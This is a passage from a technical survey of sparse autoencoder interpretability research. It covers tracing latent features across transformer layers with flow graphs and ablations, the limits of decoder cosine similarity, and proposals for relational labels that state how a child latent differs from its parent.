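The categories depend heavily on the cutoffs between high and low scores, which differ from layer to layer. In one graph, a layer 7 latent for particle physics measurements has an MLP score of 0.82 and a residual score of 0.30, while a layer 17 latent for gauge bosons (force-carrying particles) has scores of 0.79 and 0.48. The team describes both as processed, but both would count as newly created under the residual cutoff of 0.5 that the team used to build graphs for another experiment.

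The matching runs backward, from later latents to earlier ones, because a forward search would miss latents that have no predecessor. The rule matches each later latent to its nearest earlier one, so it can represent splits but not merges. In a comparison on layers 14 and 15, it explained more of the variance in the later layer than SAE Match's permutations did.

Gemma Scope's attention latents cannot be compared with residual latents in this way, so the team trained its own dictionaries on the attention output. Attention predecessors were rare in Gemma but much more common in Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. The team suspects that it did not train its attention dictionaries well enough, so the Gemma graphs may overstate how often features originate in the MLP.

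### Why the steps are short

A feature's direction drifts with depth, so distant layers are hard to compare directly. Suppose the direction at each layer has a cosine of 0.9 with the direction one layer earlier, and each turn is perpendicular to all the directions before it. After $n$ layers, the cosine with the original direction is $0.9^n$, which is about 0.35 after ten layers. An unrelated latent could easily have a cosine that high. The cosine between consecutive layers is still 0.9, so Laptev and colleagues match features one layer at a time and chain the matches together.

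Their main example starts from a layer 24 latent for particle physics and runs back to layer 0. The table gives some of the Neuronpedia labels in shortened form.

| Layer | Label of the residual latent |
|---|---|
| 0 | Neglect or care in family relationships |
| 1 | Metaphorical language and scientific terms |
| 4 | Particle physics and interactions |
| 6 | Dark matter detection and experiments |
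| 7 | Particle physics measurements |
| 11 | W and Z bosons |
| 17 | Gauge bosons and their interactions |
| 24 | Particle physics and the Standard Model |

At layer 17, the matched MLP latent has a label about gauge theories, which fits the team's view that the MLP added theoretical content there. At layer 7, the matched MLP latent has a label about datasets and classification, and the only residual match is the weak one with the dark matter latent. Neither match explains well where the particle physics content comes from. By layer 0, the label has nothing to do with physics.

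Another flow graph helps explain an odd result from earlier steering experiments, in which strongly activating a layer 12 latent labeled as mentions of London made the model write about fashion and exhibitions. The latents that precede the London latent in the graph have fashion-related labels. This suggests that a latent's predecessors can reveal content missing from its label, although the team already knew about the fashion texts when it interpreted the graph.

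### Whether matched latents fire together

To check the scores against actual activity, Laptev and colleagues sampled 250 texts each from datasets of general web text, simple children's stories, mathematical writing and Python code, and took five tokens from each text. For every active residual latent, they recorded which of its three matched predecessors were active on the same token. The possible combinations give eight groups, including one called "From nowhere" for latents with no active predecessor.

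They then compared the groups' cosine scores, counting a difference as significant at $p < 0.001$. When a predecessor was active in one group but not in the other, the score for that predecessor usually differed. For example, the attention score always differed between latents with only an MLP predecessor active and latents with both MLP and attention predecessors active.

This is good evidence that cosine and joint activity are related, but it does not show how closely. The same two groups also differed in their MLP scores in 72% of tests and in their residual scores in 67%, although the MLP predecessor was active in both groups and the residual predecessor in neither. The samples were probably large enough to make small differences significant, since 1,250 tokens with about 70 active latents each give nearly 90,000 activations per layer.

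"From nowhere" was the largest group. The team suggests that sporadic activations or matching errors may explain this. Latents also changed groups with context, so a fixed graph can show a possible source without showing which source mattered for a particular token.

In the last ten layers, more latents had only a residual predecessor active, and after layer 18 fewer had only an MLP predecessor active. The team takes this to mean that late layers create fewer new features. Balcells and colleagues had found the opposite in GPT-2 small, where turnover was highest in the late layers. The models differ, but much of the disagreement may come from the measures, since a feature can change enough to fall below a correlation cutoff of 0.95 and still have the same nearest neighbor.

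### Removing a predecessor

Firing together does not establish that one latent affects the other, so Laptev and colleagues also removed predecessors. If a predecessor with direction $d_p$ fires at strength $a$, they subtract $a\,d_p$ from the hidden state $h$ at that token:

$$h \leftarrow h - a\,d_p$$

They then let the model continue and checked whether the target latent still fired. They also measured the relative drop in its activation, so a fall from 10 to 4 counts as 0.6. The test covered 13,106 active latents at layers 6, 12 and 18, with four rules for choosing what to remove:

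- the partner given by a permutation
- the latent with the highest cosine
- all five latents with the highest cosines
- one of those five at random

Choosing at random from the top five silenced the target much less often than choosing the best match, so the order within the top five is informative. For MLP and attention predecessors, removing all five did about as well as removing the best one. The rules differed mainly when a target had both a residual predecessor and a module predecessor.

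In those mixed cases, removing one predecessor weakened the target less than when that predecessor was the only active one. Silencing the target usually required removing all of them. Removing the residual predecessor sometimes silenced the module's latent as well, which suggests that the module was computing its latent from the residual one.

Part of the best match's advantage follows from geometry. Suppose a target's encoder and decoder directions are the same, and two candidate predecessors each fire at 10. Removing a predecessor with a cosine of 0.9 to the target directly subtracts 9 from the target's input, while removing one with a cosine of 0.3 subtracts 3. Removing the first should therefore have a larger effect even if the model does nothing else with either latent. The link is still causal, because the target depends on a direction that the predecessor supplies, but it is mostly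 evidence that the direction persists and weaker evidence of how the model computes new features.

Laptev and colleagues also used flow graphs for steering, changing the model's output by strengthening or weakening latents. To suppress scientific topics, they started with ten physics-related latents and used the graphs to find related ones in other layers. Intervening across several layers suppressed the topic better than intervening on the initial latents alone. When they promoted a topic, intervening across several layers strengthened the theme but often made the text less coherent. The suppression test used a single prompt, so it is weak evidence about the method in general.

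Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tested a stricter rule that links two latents only if they fire on the same input and their decoder cosine exceeds a threshold. They kept the links that were more common on examples of the behavior they wanted to change. Of the nine methods they compared, only this one reduced the unwanted behavior in all eight combinations of model and task while keeping the text fluent. For Gemma 2 2B, however, they used dictionaries only at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, so each link skips five layers. They say their criteria approximate causal influence but don't guarantee that any individual link is causal. Successful steering shows that the directions are useful as a set, but some of the links between them could still be wrong.

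### Strong effects with low cosines

Balcells and colleagues had already found that how similarly two latents fire only weakly predicts how much switching off the earlier one changes the later one. They sampled about 1,100 pairs for each similarity measure, spread evenly across the range of scores, so the result does not come only from the many pairs with scores near zero. But they measured the raw change in the later latent's activation. A latent that normally reaches 50 can change by more than one that normally reaches 2, even if its link to the earlier latent is weaker, and this could hide part of the relationship.

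Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, adjust for this by dividing each effect by the later latent's standard deviation. They also study three latents at a time: a state latent $s$ in the residual stream before a layer, an update latent $u$ in that layer's MLP output, and a target latent $t$ in the residual stream after the layer. If $z_t$ is the target's activation, they rank these triples by

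$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\operatorname{sd}(z_t)}$$

The conditions mean that the named latents are active. Suppose the target's average activation is 0.1 overall, 1 when the state latent is active, 2 when the update latent is active, and 6 when both are. The numerator is then $6 - 1 - 2 + 0.1 = 3.1$. A high score means the target is more active when both latents fire than we would expect from its average activation for each latent considered separately.

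To test a triple, the team finds tokens where the state and update are both active. They subtract the update's contribution from the MLP output, rebuild the residual stream and encode it again. If $\tilde{z}_t$ is the target's new activation, the effect is

$$A = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde{z}_t \mid s,u]}{\operatorname{sd}(z_t)}$$

They call an effect strong if $A$ is at least 2 or at most −2, so suppressing a target counts as well as activating it. Their main run used TopK dictionaries they trained themselves for Pythia-160M. A second run used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for Gemma 3 4B, but they tested only the highest-ranked triples to save computing time.

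| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by removal | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 (14.5%) | 12,139 (40.5%) |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The two cosines compare the target's decoder direction with those of the state and the update. In Pythia, a cutoff of 0.7 on either cosine would miss almost nine out of ten strong effects.

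In the same run, 2,254 of the 3,211 triples whose update and target had a cosine of at least 0.7 showed a strong effect (70.2%), compared with 13.8% of all other triples. A cosine that high multiplied the odds of a strong effect by about 14, so it is fair evidence of a link. A lower cosine reduced the odds by only about 6%, which makes it very weak evidence that there is no link. These triples had already passed filters for firing together. For two latents picked at random, a low cosine would probably be a better sign that they are unrelated.

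In Gemma, cosine did better. The 30,000 triples with the highest update cosines, 13% of the filtered triples, included 68.2% of the known strong effects. Ranking by state cosine found 13.8%, about what a random choice would. This difference makes sense because the test removed the update and left the state in place. These results do not show how many strong effects cosine would find or miss among the 201,198 triples that the team did not test.

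The 88.0% figure is a miss rate for a fixed cutoff, which flow graphs do not use. Laptev and colleagues take the best match whatever its cosine and then apply a threshold that depends on the layer. A strong update with a cosine of 0.5 could still be the target's best match in the MLP dictionary. Finding the miss rate for flow graphs would require counting how often the latent with the strong effect was also the nearest neighbor.

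### How a low-cosine latent can have a strong effect

A target fires according to its encoder direction, which decoder cosine ignores. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do? (2026)* treats each latent as a pair of directions for this reason. In the Pythia test, the MLP output goes straight into the residual stream that the target reads. Removing an update that fires at $z_u$ therefore changes the target's value before the activation rule by exactly

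$$-z_u\,(e_t \cdot d_u)$$

where $e_t$ is the target's encoder direction and $d_u$ is the update's decoder direction. If the update fires at 20 and the dot product is 0.2, removal subtracts 4, enough to silence a target that normally fires at 4. Decoder cosine leaves out the update's strength and uses the wrong direction for the target. The product $e_t \cdot d_u$ would be a fairer test of what the weights alone can predict, and it is no harder to compute.

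A target feature can also draw on the earlier state, attention and the MLP at once. Its similarity to each source could then fall below a cutoff of 0.7, as it could for a composite of three latents.

Some of the low-cosine effects that Droste and colleagues found could also come from competition between latents in the TopK selection, and not from the model. In a TopK dictionary, removing one latent's contribution can push a second latent out of the selection and let a third one in. Li measured this for pairs of adjacent layers in Pythia models. Switching off one latent changed which latents the next layer's dictionary selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for most of the change in the code. In a pair of ReLU dictionaries, which have no such competition, latents that started or stopped firing accounted for only about 5% of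 the change. The size of the problem may differ in the dictionaries that Droste and colleagues trained, which kept 100 latents per token, compared with 16 or 32 in Li's TopK dictionaries.

The threshold for a "strong" effect is also lower than it sounds. A dictionary with 33,024 latents and 100 active per token has an average firing rate of 0.3%. If a latent with that rate always fires at strength $a$, its standard deviation over all tokens is about $0.055a$, so a change of two standard deviations is only 11% of its normal activation. Many of the 38,125 effects may be much larger than this, but the count does not show how many targets depend mainly on the update.

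It would also help to measure how specific the effects are. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation (2026)* measures specificity in a toy model with known features by dividing the drop in the intended feature by the average change in all the others. An update that shifts hundreds of latents slightly would have a low ratio. The same comparison on a language model could distinguish a link to one target from general disruption.

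The evidence that the state and the update act together is weaker than the triples suggest. In the main test, Droste and colleagues use the state only to select tokens. In a separate test, they removed the state and measured the update, and 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs had a strong effect. This is good evidence that MLP latents depend on earlier residual latents, but it does not show that the update affects the target differently when the state is present. One could test this by removing the same update on tokens where the state is inactive and comparing the results. The counts may also repeat some links, since the same update and target can appear in many triples with different states.

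### Resemblance and causation

The two studies measure different relationships. A flow graph links the target to earlier latents that resemble it, which can show that a feature persisted or changed gradually. The removal test identifies latents that make the target fire, and their meanings can be quite different from the target's.

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an early attention output of GPT-2 small that fires on text inside square brackets. A latent for the opening bracket activates it, mostly through a single attention head, and a latent for the closing bracket suppresses it through the same head. At one token in their example, the opening-bracket latent contributed 314% of the final activation, and negative contributions from other latents offset the excess.

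The opening-bracket latent fires on the bracket, while the latent it activates fires on later tokens. Coverage could therefore be close to zero even though one latent is the main cause of the other. Both the co-activation test and the triples compare latents at the same token, so neither would find this link. A label that presents one latent as a narrower version of the other wouldn't fit either, because being inside brackets is not a kind of opening bracket.

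The team traced these causes with transcoders, sparse dictionaries that reconstruct an MLP's output from its input. Once the attention pattern is fixed, an earlier latent's contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by a constant that combines the earlier latent's decoder weights with the later latent's encoder weights, as in the formula for removing an update. Transcoders have their own latents, so one cannot simply copy their links to the residual-stream dictionaries in Gemma Scope.

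### Learning the links during training

Another approach is to train dictionaries so that the links are easier to follow. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) does this with a method called S2S. The method first trains a sparse dictionary at each layer to predict the next layer's activations. It then works backward from the last layer, training each dictionary so that its prediction activates the right latents in the next one.

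Each link's weight is the earlier latent's decoder direction multiplied by the encoder direction of a latent at the next layer. The share of the total absolute weight that goes to the strongest successor shows how concentrated the links are. Over 20 chains in GPT-2 Large, this share averaged 0.28 at the first step and 0.24 at the fourth, compared with 0.17 and 0.15 for dictionaries trained to preserve the model's final output. One latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", kept a concentrated successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A latent for speech split into one for content and one for attribution.

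Concentrated weights are easy to produce, though, and do not prove that a link is meaningful. As a control, Kaneko and colleagues trained an unrestricted map directly from one layer's latents to the next layer's. Averaged over eight models, the control's five strongest links held 77% of the weight, compared with 54% for S2S. But the latents' values before TopK selection predicted only 31% of the variance in the next layer's values, compared with 59% for S2S. Copying the activation forward without learning anything did about as well as the control.

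S2S also did better when a language model compared descriptions of linked latents. The model classified 72% of S2S pairs as sharing a concept, compared with 48% for the dictionaries trained on the final output and 2% for random pairs. The test covered only 50 latents per method at one layer. S2S looks promising for new dictionaries, but it trains new latents, so it cannot link the ones that already have public labels.

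### How errors add up along a chain

A chain of fairly reliable links becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each link is correct with probability $q$ and errors are independent, all $n$ links are correct with probability $q^n$.

| Correct at each step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 27% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 8% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 29% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 79% |

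The first row uses the 72% agreement rate for S2S as an example, although agreement between descriptions is not quite the same as a correct link. The last column uses the length of the particle physics trace, which runs from layer 24 to layer 0. Even with 95% accuracy at every step, a trace that long would probably contain at least one wrong link.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because latents for single names seem to persist especially well, while others may be hard to match at every layer. In the extreme case where 72% of latents always match correctly and the rest never do, 72% of chains would be correct at any length. The table therefore shows that long chains can be unreliable, but it doesn't estimate how often chains in Gemma are correct.

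A chain can also drift without a clear mistake at any step. A latent for evidence can be matched to one for court evidence, and that one to a latent for court procedure. Each matched pair is close enough to share a description, but the first and last latents are quite different. Comparing those two on the same text would reveal the drift, which checking each link separately could miss.

Cutting the graph at weak links also helps. In one steering experiment, Laptev and colleagues ended a trace wherever the residual score fell below 0.5. This rule would stop the particle physics trace at layer 17 or sooner, because the residual score there is 0.48. It would remove the link to the family-relationships latent at layer 0, but it would also remove the earlier particle physics latents, some of which may be real predecessors.

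## Writing labels that state the difference

A relational label describes what a latent shares with its matched parent, or with its match in an earlier layer, and how the two differ. Classical definitions also give a shared category and a difference, as in "a square is a rectangle with four equal sides." For example, the label "Legal language: court citations" includes both parts, while "Legal terms" would be true of the same latent but would leave out the difference.

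### Why separately written labels fail

In GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues found a chain of six latents in layers 0 to 5, each correlated at 0.96 or higher with a latent in the next layer. All six are pass-throughs, but GPT-3.5 gave them six different labels.

| Layer | Label | Correlation with the next latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Terms related to panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1 | Phrases related to feelings of intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
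| 2 | Instances of the word "panic" | 0.99 |
| 3 | Words related to feelings of fear or distress | 0.99 |
| 4 | Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
| 5 | Words related to the concept of panic | 0.96 |

The correlations suggest that little changes from one layer to the next, although someone reading only the labels could think that the model turns panic into fear and then into a sense of crisis. Small changes can still add up, and the five links between these latents guarantee only that the correlation between the first and the last is at least about 0.64. Before giving the whole chain one label, it would be sensible to check that label against texts from both ends.

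Comparing the labels of closely matched latents can also expose mistakes. One layer 0 latent had a label about padding and cushioning, while its match in layer 1, with a correlation of 0.99, had a label about flat objects used for writing, gaming or medicine. Their top tokens showed that both respond to "pad" and "pads", so neither label was right, and copying one latent's label to the other would have replaced one error with another. In two other pairs, a latent labeled as a country or region matched one correctly labeled as the string "ria", and a latent labeled as names followed by a country or position matched one correctly labeled as the string "aur".

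Separate labels can also suggest a narrowing that did not happen. A layer 10 latent labeled as people's names has a correlation of 0.976 with a layer 11 latent labeled as the name "Don". The layer 10 latent probably responded mostly to "Don" already, and its label was too broad. By the square-root rule described earlier, a child with a similarity of 0.976 after a clean split would have about 95% of its parent's energy.

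The opposite failure is giving many latents the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labeled by hand. The experts used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 latents. On average, knowing a latent's label still left as much uncertainty as choosing among about seven equally likely latents.

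The experts often knew more about a latent than they put in its label. They added notes to 70 latents, and 39 of those notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Notes on the "plural nouns" latents mentioned algebra, scientific writing and multiple languages. A relational label would include restrictions like these.

Repeating a label is sometimes fine, though. Of the 106 labels that appeared more than once, 60 appeared in at least two layers. McCann argues that latents in different layers cannot be the same feature, but allows that some repetition may be harmless. For a pass-through like the "panic" latent, repeating the label seems right. Matching distinguishes this case from two different latents that share a vague label.

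### A procedure and a worked example

The following procedure labels a latent together with its matches. It should start with the broadest latents, because a mistake in a parent's label can carry over to all its children.

1. Match the latent to possible parents or predecessors. Use decoder directions or probes as well as joint firing, since an absorbed parent rarely fires with its child.
2. Classify the relation, for example as a narrower child, a composite or a pass-through.
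3. Collect examples on which both latents fire, and a contrast set on which the parent or a sibling fires but the new latent does not. Separately collect examples on which the new latent fires without the parent.
4. Give the explainer the parent's label, the shared examples and the contrast set, and ask what restriction separates the two sets.
5. Check whether the parent's label covers the examples on which the parent did not fire. If it does, revise that label to mention the gap.

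The table starts with a pair of latents from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), a parent for US states and a child for Midwestern states. Both fire on "Chicago", which is a city, so "US places" would be a better label for the parent. The other two children in the table are hypothetical, as are all the counts, which assume a sample of a million tokens.

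| Latent | Tokens | Shared with the parent | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US places (parent) | 2,000 | | |
| Midwest | 400 | 380 | 0.95 |
| South | 500 | 480 | 0.96 |
| Texas | 150 | 3 | 0.02 |

The Midwest latent is a narrower child. The parent fires on 95% of the Midwest latent's tokens, but the Midwest latent fires on 19% of the parent's. Its contrast set comes from the 1,620 tokens where only the parent fires.

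Suppose the shared examples mention Ohio, Iowa and Chicago. If every contrast example came from the Southern sibling, such as Georgia and Alabama, the explainer could reasonably answer "in the North". Adding Oregon and Boston, on which only the parent fires, rules out that answer. A good contrast set mixes examples from siblings with other examples from the parent. The parent should probably also fire about as strongly on the contrast examples as on the shared ones. Otherwise the explainer may describe whatever makes the parent fire strongly.

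With these examples, the explainer should answer "in the Midwest", which gives the label "US places: in the Midwest". The prompt should also allow the answer "no visible restriction", because some latents may differ only because of the random seed, and requiring a restriction would produce an invented one.

The Texas latent fails the coverage test. Suppose its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the parent's, which suggests absorption. The two latents share almost no examples, so the explainer has to compare texts about Texas with the other texts on which the parent fires. The label "US places" covers Texas, but the parent almost never fires on Texas tokens. The Texas tokens it misses are about 7% of those the label should cover, which seems enough to change the label to "US places, except Texas".

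When a parent latent has dozens of exceptions, as some of the first-letter latents described earlier do, a general note that it often misses more specific cases would be easier to read than a full list.

No published system for language models seems to carry out this whole procedure. The matching and classification steps use tested measures described in earlier sections. Drawing a contrast set from a matched parent, asking for the restriction, and revising the parent's label are proposals. The closest tests are on image models and cover only parts of these steps.

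### Label forms for each relation

The wording should depend on the relation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe splitting and absorption in terms of sets of inputs, and their definitions lead naturally to two of the forms. Let $P$ and $C$ be the tokens on which the parent and child fire, $R$ the tokens that meet some restriction, and $K$ all the tokens that the parent's label describes. A narrower child and an absorbed parent are then approximately

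$$C \approx P \cap R, \qquad P \approx K \setminus C$$

The intersection corresponds to a label with a restriction, and the subtraction to a label with "except". The table extends this to the other relations.

| Relation | Typical evidence | Label form | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower child | High coverage, low converse | Parent's label: restriction | US places: in the Midwest |
| Absorbed case, child | Low coverage, similar direction | Parent's label: case (missing from parent) | US places: Texas (missing from parent) |
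| Absorbed case, parent | The child fires where the parent should | Label, except case | US places, except Texas |
| Composite | High coverage by two parents | Plain name (both parents) | French statutes (French + legal) |
| Pass-through | Very high correlation across layers | Earlier label, unchanged | The word "panic" (as in layer 2) |
| Narrower in a later layer | High coverage by an earlier latent, low converse | Earlier label: restriction (layer) | Evidence: in court (narrowed from layer 2) |
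| Novel | No match in the other dictionary | Plain label (no parent found) | Crossword clues (no parent found at 16K) |

A narrower child can have a very specific restriction. He et al. describe a latent whose public label was about third-person singular verbs, but text written from that label did not activate it. Using their explainer, they found that it fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. If a broader latent for "hates" existed, the relational label would be "the word 'hates': in film titles".

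Siblings' restrictions should rarely overlap if the parent has split cleanly. In the Tree SAEs of Cao and colleagues, children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time on average. Two siblings labeled "in the Midwest" and "around the Great Lakes" would therefore be worth rechecking. The restrictions don't have to cover everything the parent represents, because a parent can fire when none of its children do.

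A composite's two parents sometimes combine into a natural definition. In GPT-2 small, when a latent for renovating buildings fires, a latent for redesigning things and another for construction and refurbishment are almost always active too. "Redesign: of buildings" would work well as a label for the renovation latent. The Estonia latent's parents combine less well. One of their labels also mentions people involved in legal matters, so the joined labels would be much harder to understand than "Estonia". The form for composites therefore starts with a plain name and puts the parents in brackets.

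For a pass-through, one explainer call on examples from all the layers in the chain could replace a separate call for each layer. Copying a label from one latent to its closest match is even simpler. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a similar rule as a baseline, giving each new latent the description of the most similar latent in the training set. Copying would have given a wrong label in the "pad" case, so it is safer to check the label against the tokens first.

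If a latent is a narrower version of one in an earlier layer, its label needs the earlier layer's number. For example, the layer 7 latent for "Special" described earlier could be labeled "the word 'special': in law enforcement titles (narrowed from layer 5)", so that readers know how it relates to the broader latent and where to find that latent. Without the layer number, a reader could mistake the two for a parent and child in the same dictionary.

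For a novel latent, "no parent found" is a safer label than "new", because retraining at the same width can also leave some latents without a match. The label should name the dictionary searched, because a parent may exist at another width.

### Tests of contrast sets

The best evidence that contrast examples improve labels comes from images. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) labeled the 200 latents with the highest average activation in a 30,000-latent dictionary for the image model CLIP. For each latent, they gave a vision-language model the nine images that activated the latent most and asked for three labels. In a second condition, they added nine contrast images and asked for concepts present in all of the original nine images and absent from the contrast images.

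Each contrast image was the one most similar to an activating image among those on which the latent's activation was below its average. For one latent, the activating images showed women in various settings and the contrast images mostly showed men. The contrast led the model to write labels about women instead of the broader labels, such as human activity, that it wrote without the contrast images.

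Averaged over several vision-language models, the results were:

| | Activating images only | With contrast images |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct labels out of 600 | 390 | 529 |
| Average length in characters | 10.7 | 13.1 |

Labels could be more distinct but still wrong, so Bouanani and colleagues also tested accuracy. They used another model to rate how well each label fit a set of images, then correlated those ratings with the latent's activations. Contrast images improved this correlation significantly for all but one of the vision-language models, with the largest gain above 18%. This is fairly good evidence for contrast sets in general, but it doesn't test contrast sets from a matched parent, because the contrast images came from a search for similar images. Such images will often fall within the parent's scope, but the search doesn't guarantee it.

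Labelers for language model features have used negative examples, but generally not close ones. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, relabeled some latents in a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B by giving a language model ten random phrases that activated the latent and ten that did not. In the US places example, a 32-token phrase contains on average about 0.05 tokens on which the parent fires and the Midwest latent does not, so ten random phrases would contain about 0.5. The explainer would usually have no examples from Oregon or Boston, and could easily label the Midwest latent "US places".

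McCann proposes scoring labels with closer contrast texts, taken from the latents with the highest Jaccard overlap with the one being tested, but has not yet run this test. Jaccard overlap would be a poor way to find contrast examples for a relational label, because less closely related latents could rank above the parent. The Midwest latent's overlap with its parent is only 0.19, and the Texas latent's is about 0.001. Starting from the matched parent avoids this problem.

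*SAGE* (2025) is the nearest precedent for the revision step. It describes an agent that proposes several explanations of a latent, tests them on the dictionary, and refines them over several rounds. The same loop could test a label such as "US places, except Texas" by writing texts about Texas and checking that the parent does not fire. SAGE was designed for individual latents, so finding the exceptions would still depend on matching.

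### Using the parent to name the child

One system for images, CFM, does use parents when it names children. Wittenmayer and colleagues name a latent by comparing its decoder direction with CLIP's embeddings of many words and phrases. Using the direction alone worked for general latents but often failed for specific ones. The dictionary is Matryoshka-trained, so a later latent mostly adds what earlier ones have left out. For example, a latent for baked potatoes was named "Inspiron", a brand of laptop.

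They therefore add the parents' directions before searching for a name:

$$v_c = b + 1.33\Big(w_c\,d_c + \sum_{p} C_{pc}\,w_p\,d_p\Big)$$

Here $b$ is the decoder bias, $d_c$ is the child's direction, and each $d_p$ is a parent's direction. The weights $w_c$ and $w_p$ are the latents' average activations on the 30 image patches that activate the child most, and $C_{pc}$ is the weighted coverage from the earlier section on parents. The factor of 1.33 strengthens the latents' directions relative to the bias. The name is the word or phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with $v_c$. The sum can include several parents, so the method also suits composites.

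The resulting label names the whole child, such as "baked potato", without separating the restriction "baked" from the kind "potato". Because the method uses the parents' directions rather than their labels, a bad parent label can't affect the child's. To get a relational label, one would still have to work out what the child's name adds to the parent's.

Wittenmayer and colleagues tested the names by asking a vision-language model whether the top ten concepts that CFM assigned to an image were present in it. CFM did 42.8 percentage points better than random names from its own vocabulary, compared with gains of 26.2 and 20.4 points for two earlier systems. This is only indirect evidence for adding parents, because the systems also differed in their vocabularies and in how they represented images. The baked potato example shows what adding parents can fix, but a fair test would compare CFM's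 names with and without the parents' directions.

The closest equivalent for text is the web application for *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which lists each parent's name next to its children's names, along with how often they fire together. It doesn't explain how parents and children differ, but a user can often work out the restriction from the list if the names are accurate.

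Another approach is to decide on the hierarchy before training. *TaxoSAE* (2026) describes building a given taxonomy, such as one of animals, into a dictionary's latents, so that each concept's broader category is known from the start. This could work well when a good taxonomy exists, but it does not help with the latents in Gemma Scope, which have no assigned concepts.

### Reading the difference from a decoder direction

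The explainer could also try to read the restriction from the weights. Balcells and colleagues suggested comparing the decoder directions of a general latent and a more specific one in a later layer to find where they differ. One way to do this is to remove the parent's component from the child's direction. If both directions have length 1, the remainder is

$$r = d_c - (d_c \cdot d_p)\,d_p$$

and its length is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is their decoder cosine.

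In the simple model of absorption, the parent's direction is $f_1$ and the child's is proportional to $f_2 + \delta f_1$. Removing the parent's direction from the child's therefore leaves a remainder that points along $f_2$ for every value of $\delta$. For the New York latent that also carries the direction for US cities, this would leave only what is specific to New York.

Removing the parent's component works less well if the parent's direction is a mixture. In the earlier hedging example, the parent latent's direction was about $0.96 f_1 + 0.29 f_2$. If a wider dictionary has a clean child latent along $f_2$, removing the parent's component leaves something proportional to $0.96 f_2 - 0.29 f_1$. This remainder includes a negative amount of the parent feature $f_1$, which the clean child did not have.

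Removing the parent's component from the child's direction may often change little, because the parent and child directions that Cao and colleagues compared were nearly perpendicular on average. In principle, the child's direction should then already represent the restriction, but the "Inspiron" example suggests that it won't always be readable.

Comparisons across layers have the opposite problem. If a pass-through's direction drifts until its cosine with the earlier direction is 0.9, the remainder has a length of 0.44 even though the meaning has not changed. A model asked to describe that remainder might invent a difference.

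Turning a direction into words requires another model. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models for this task. They added a latent's decoder direction to the model's internal activations while it read a fixed prompt, and trained the later layers to produce the latent's label without any example texts. For their main version, they used 48,000 Neuronpedia labels for a 262K dictionary at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, keeping only labels that another language model had rated as specific and well supported.

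They then tested the model on latents it had not seen and, without further training, on a 65K dictionary at the same layer. The table gives the share of generated labels that agreed with the Neuronpedia label.

| Dictionary | Standard filter | Stricter filter | Stricter filter, early latents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262K | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |
| 65K | 64.4% | 65.9% | 56.5% |

The transfer between widths is useful for relational labels because the same explainer can label parents in one dictionary and children in the other. Differences between their labels would then not come from using different explainers. The explainer may work less well in late layers. With 12,000 training labels per layer, agreement under the standard filter fell from 48.1% at layer 16 to 24.5% at layer 53.

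A generated label can differ from Neuronpedia's without being worse. For one latent, Neuronpedia's label was about lasting, enduring and eternal states, while the generated label was "forever", which was consistently the latent's strongest token. But Meng and colleagues chose this example to illustrate differences, so it does not show how often the generated labels are better.

They also added two latents' directions at once, each at half strength. Directions for river names and overflowing produced "river overflow", which combines the two ideas rather than just listing them. Directions for love and coffee produced "love of coffee". This could be an easy way to draft a label for a composite from its parents' directions, although these are also selected examples.

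Subtraction looks harder, because when Meng and colleagues reversed a direction, its description usually changed to something related rather than its opposite. The label for a lessons latent became "lesson plan", and the label for a recent-events latent became "dates and years". So if a remainder contains a negative amount of the parent feature, the model may add some related idea to the label. Meng and colleagues did not test a child's direction with its parent's direction removed.

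The method also rescales every direction to the same strength, so a remainder with a length of 0.1 would have as much influence as a complete decoder direction, even if it was mostly noise. Anyone trying this should check each remainder's length first, and probably discard the short ones.

Subtraction can remove too much, as work on images shows. Besides asking for new labels, Bouanani and colleagues chose labels by subtracting the contrast images' embeddings from those of the activating images. This helped change one latent's label from "spider" to "spider web", which activated the latent much more strongly. But for a latent that responded to elephants, the contrast images showed other animals in the same habitats. Subtracting them removed much of the information about animals, and the label became "elephant tree", a kind of plant. Subtracting half as much gave "African elephant". A relational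 label should be less prone to this error because it keeps the broader category, as in "animals: elephants".

A researcher can also look at which output tokens a direction promotes, without training another model. A remainder's token scores are the child's scores minus $c$ times the parent's, up to an overall scale. This could distinguish latents like the two base64 ones described earlier, which promoted nearly the same next tokens except for digits.

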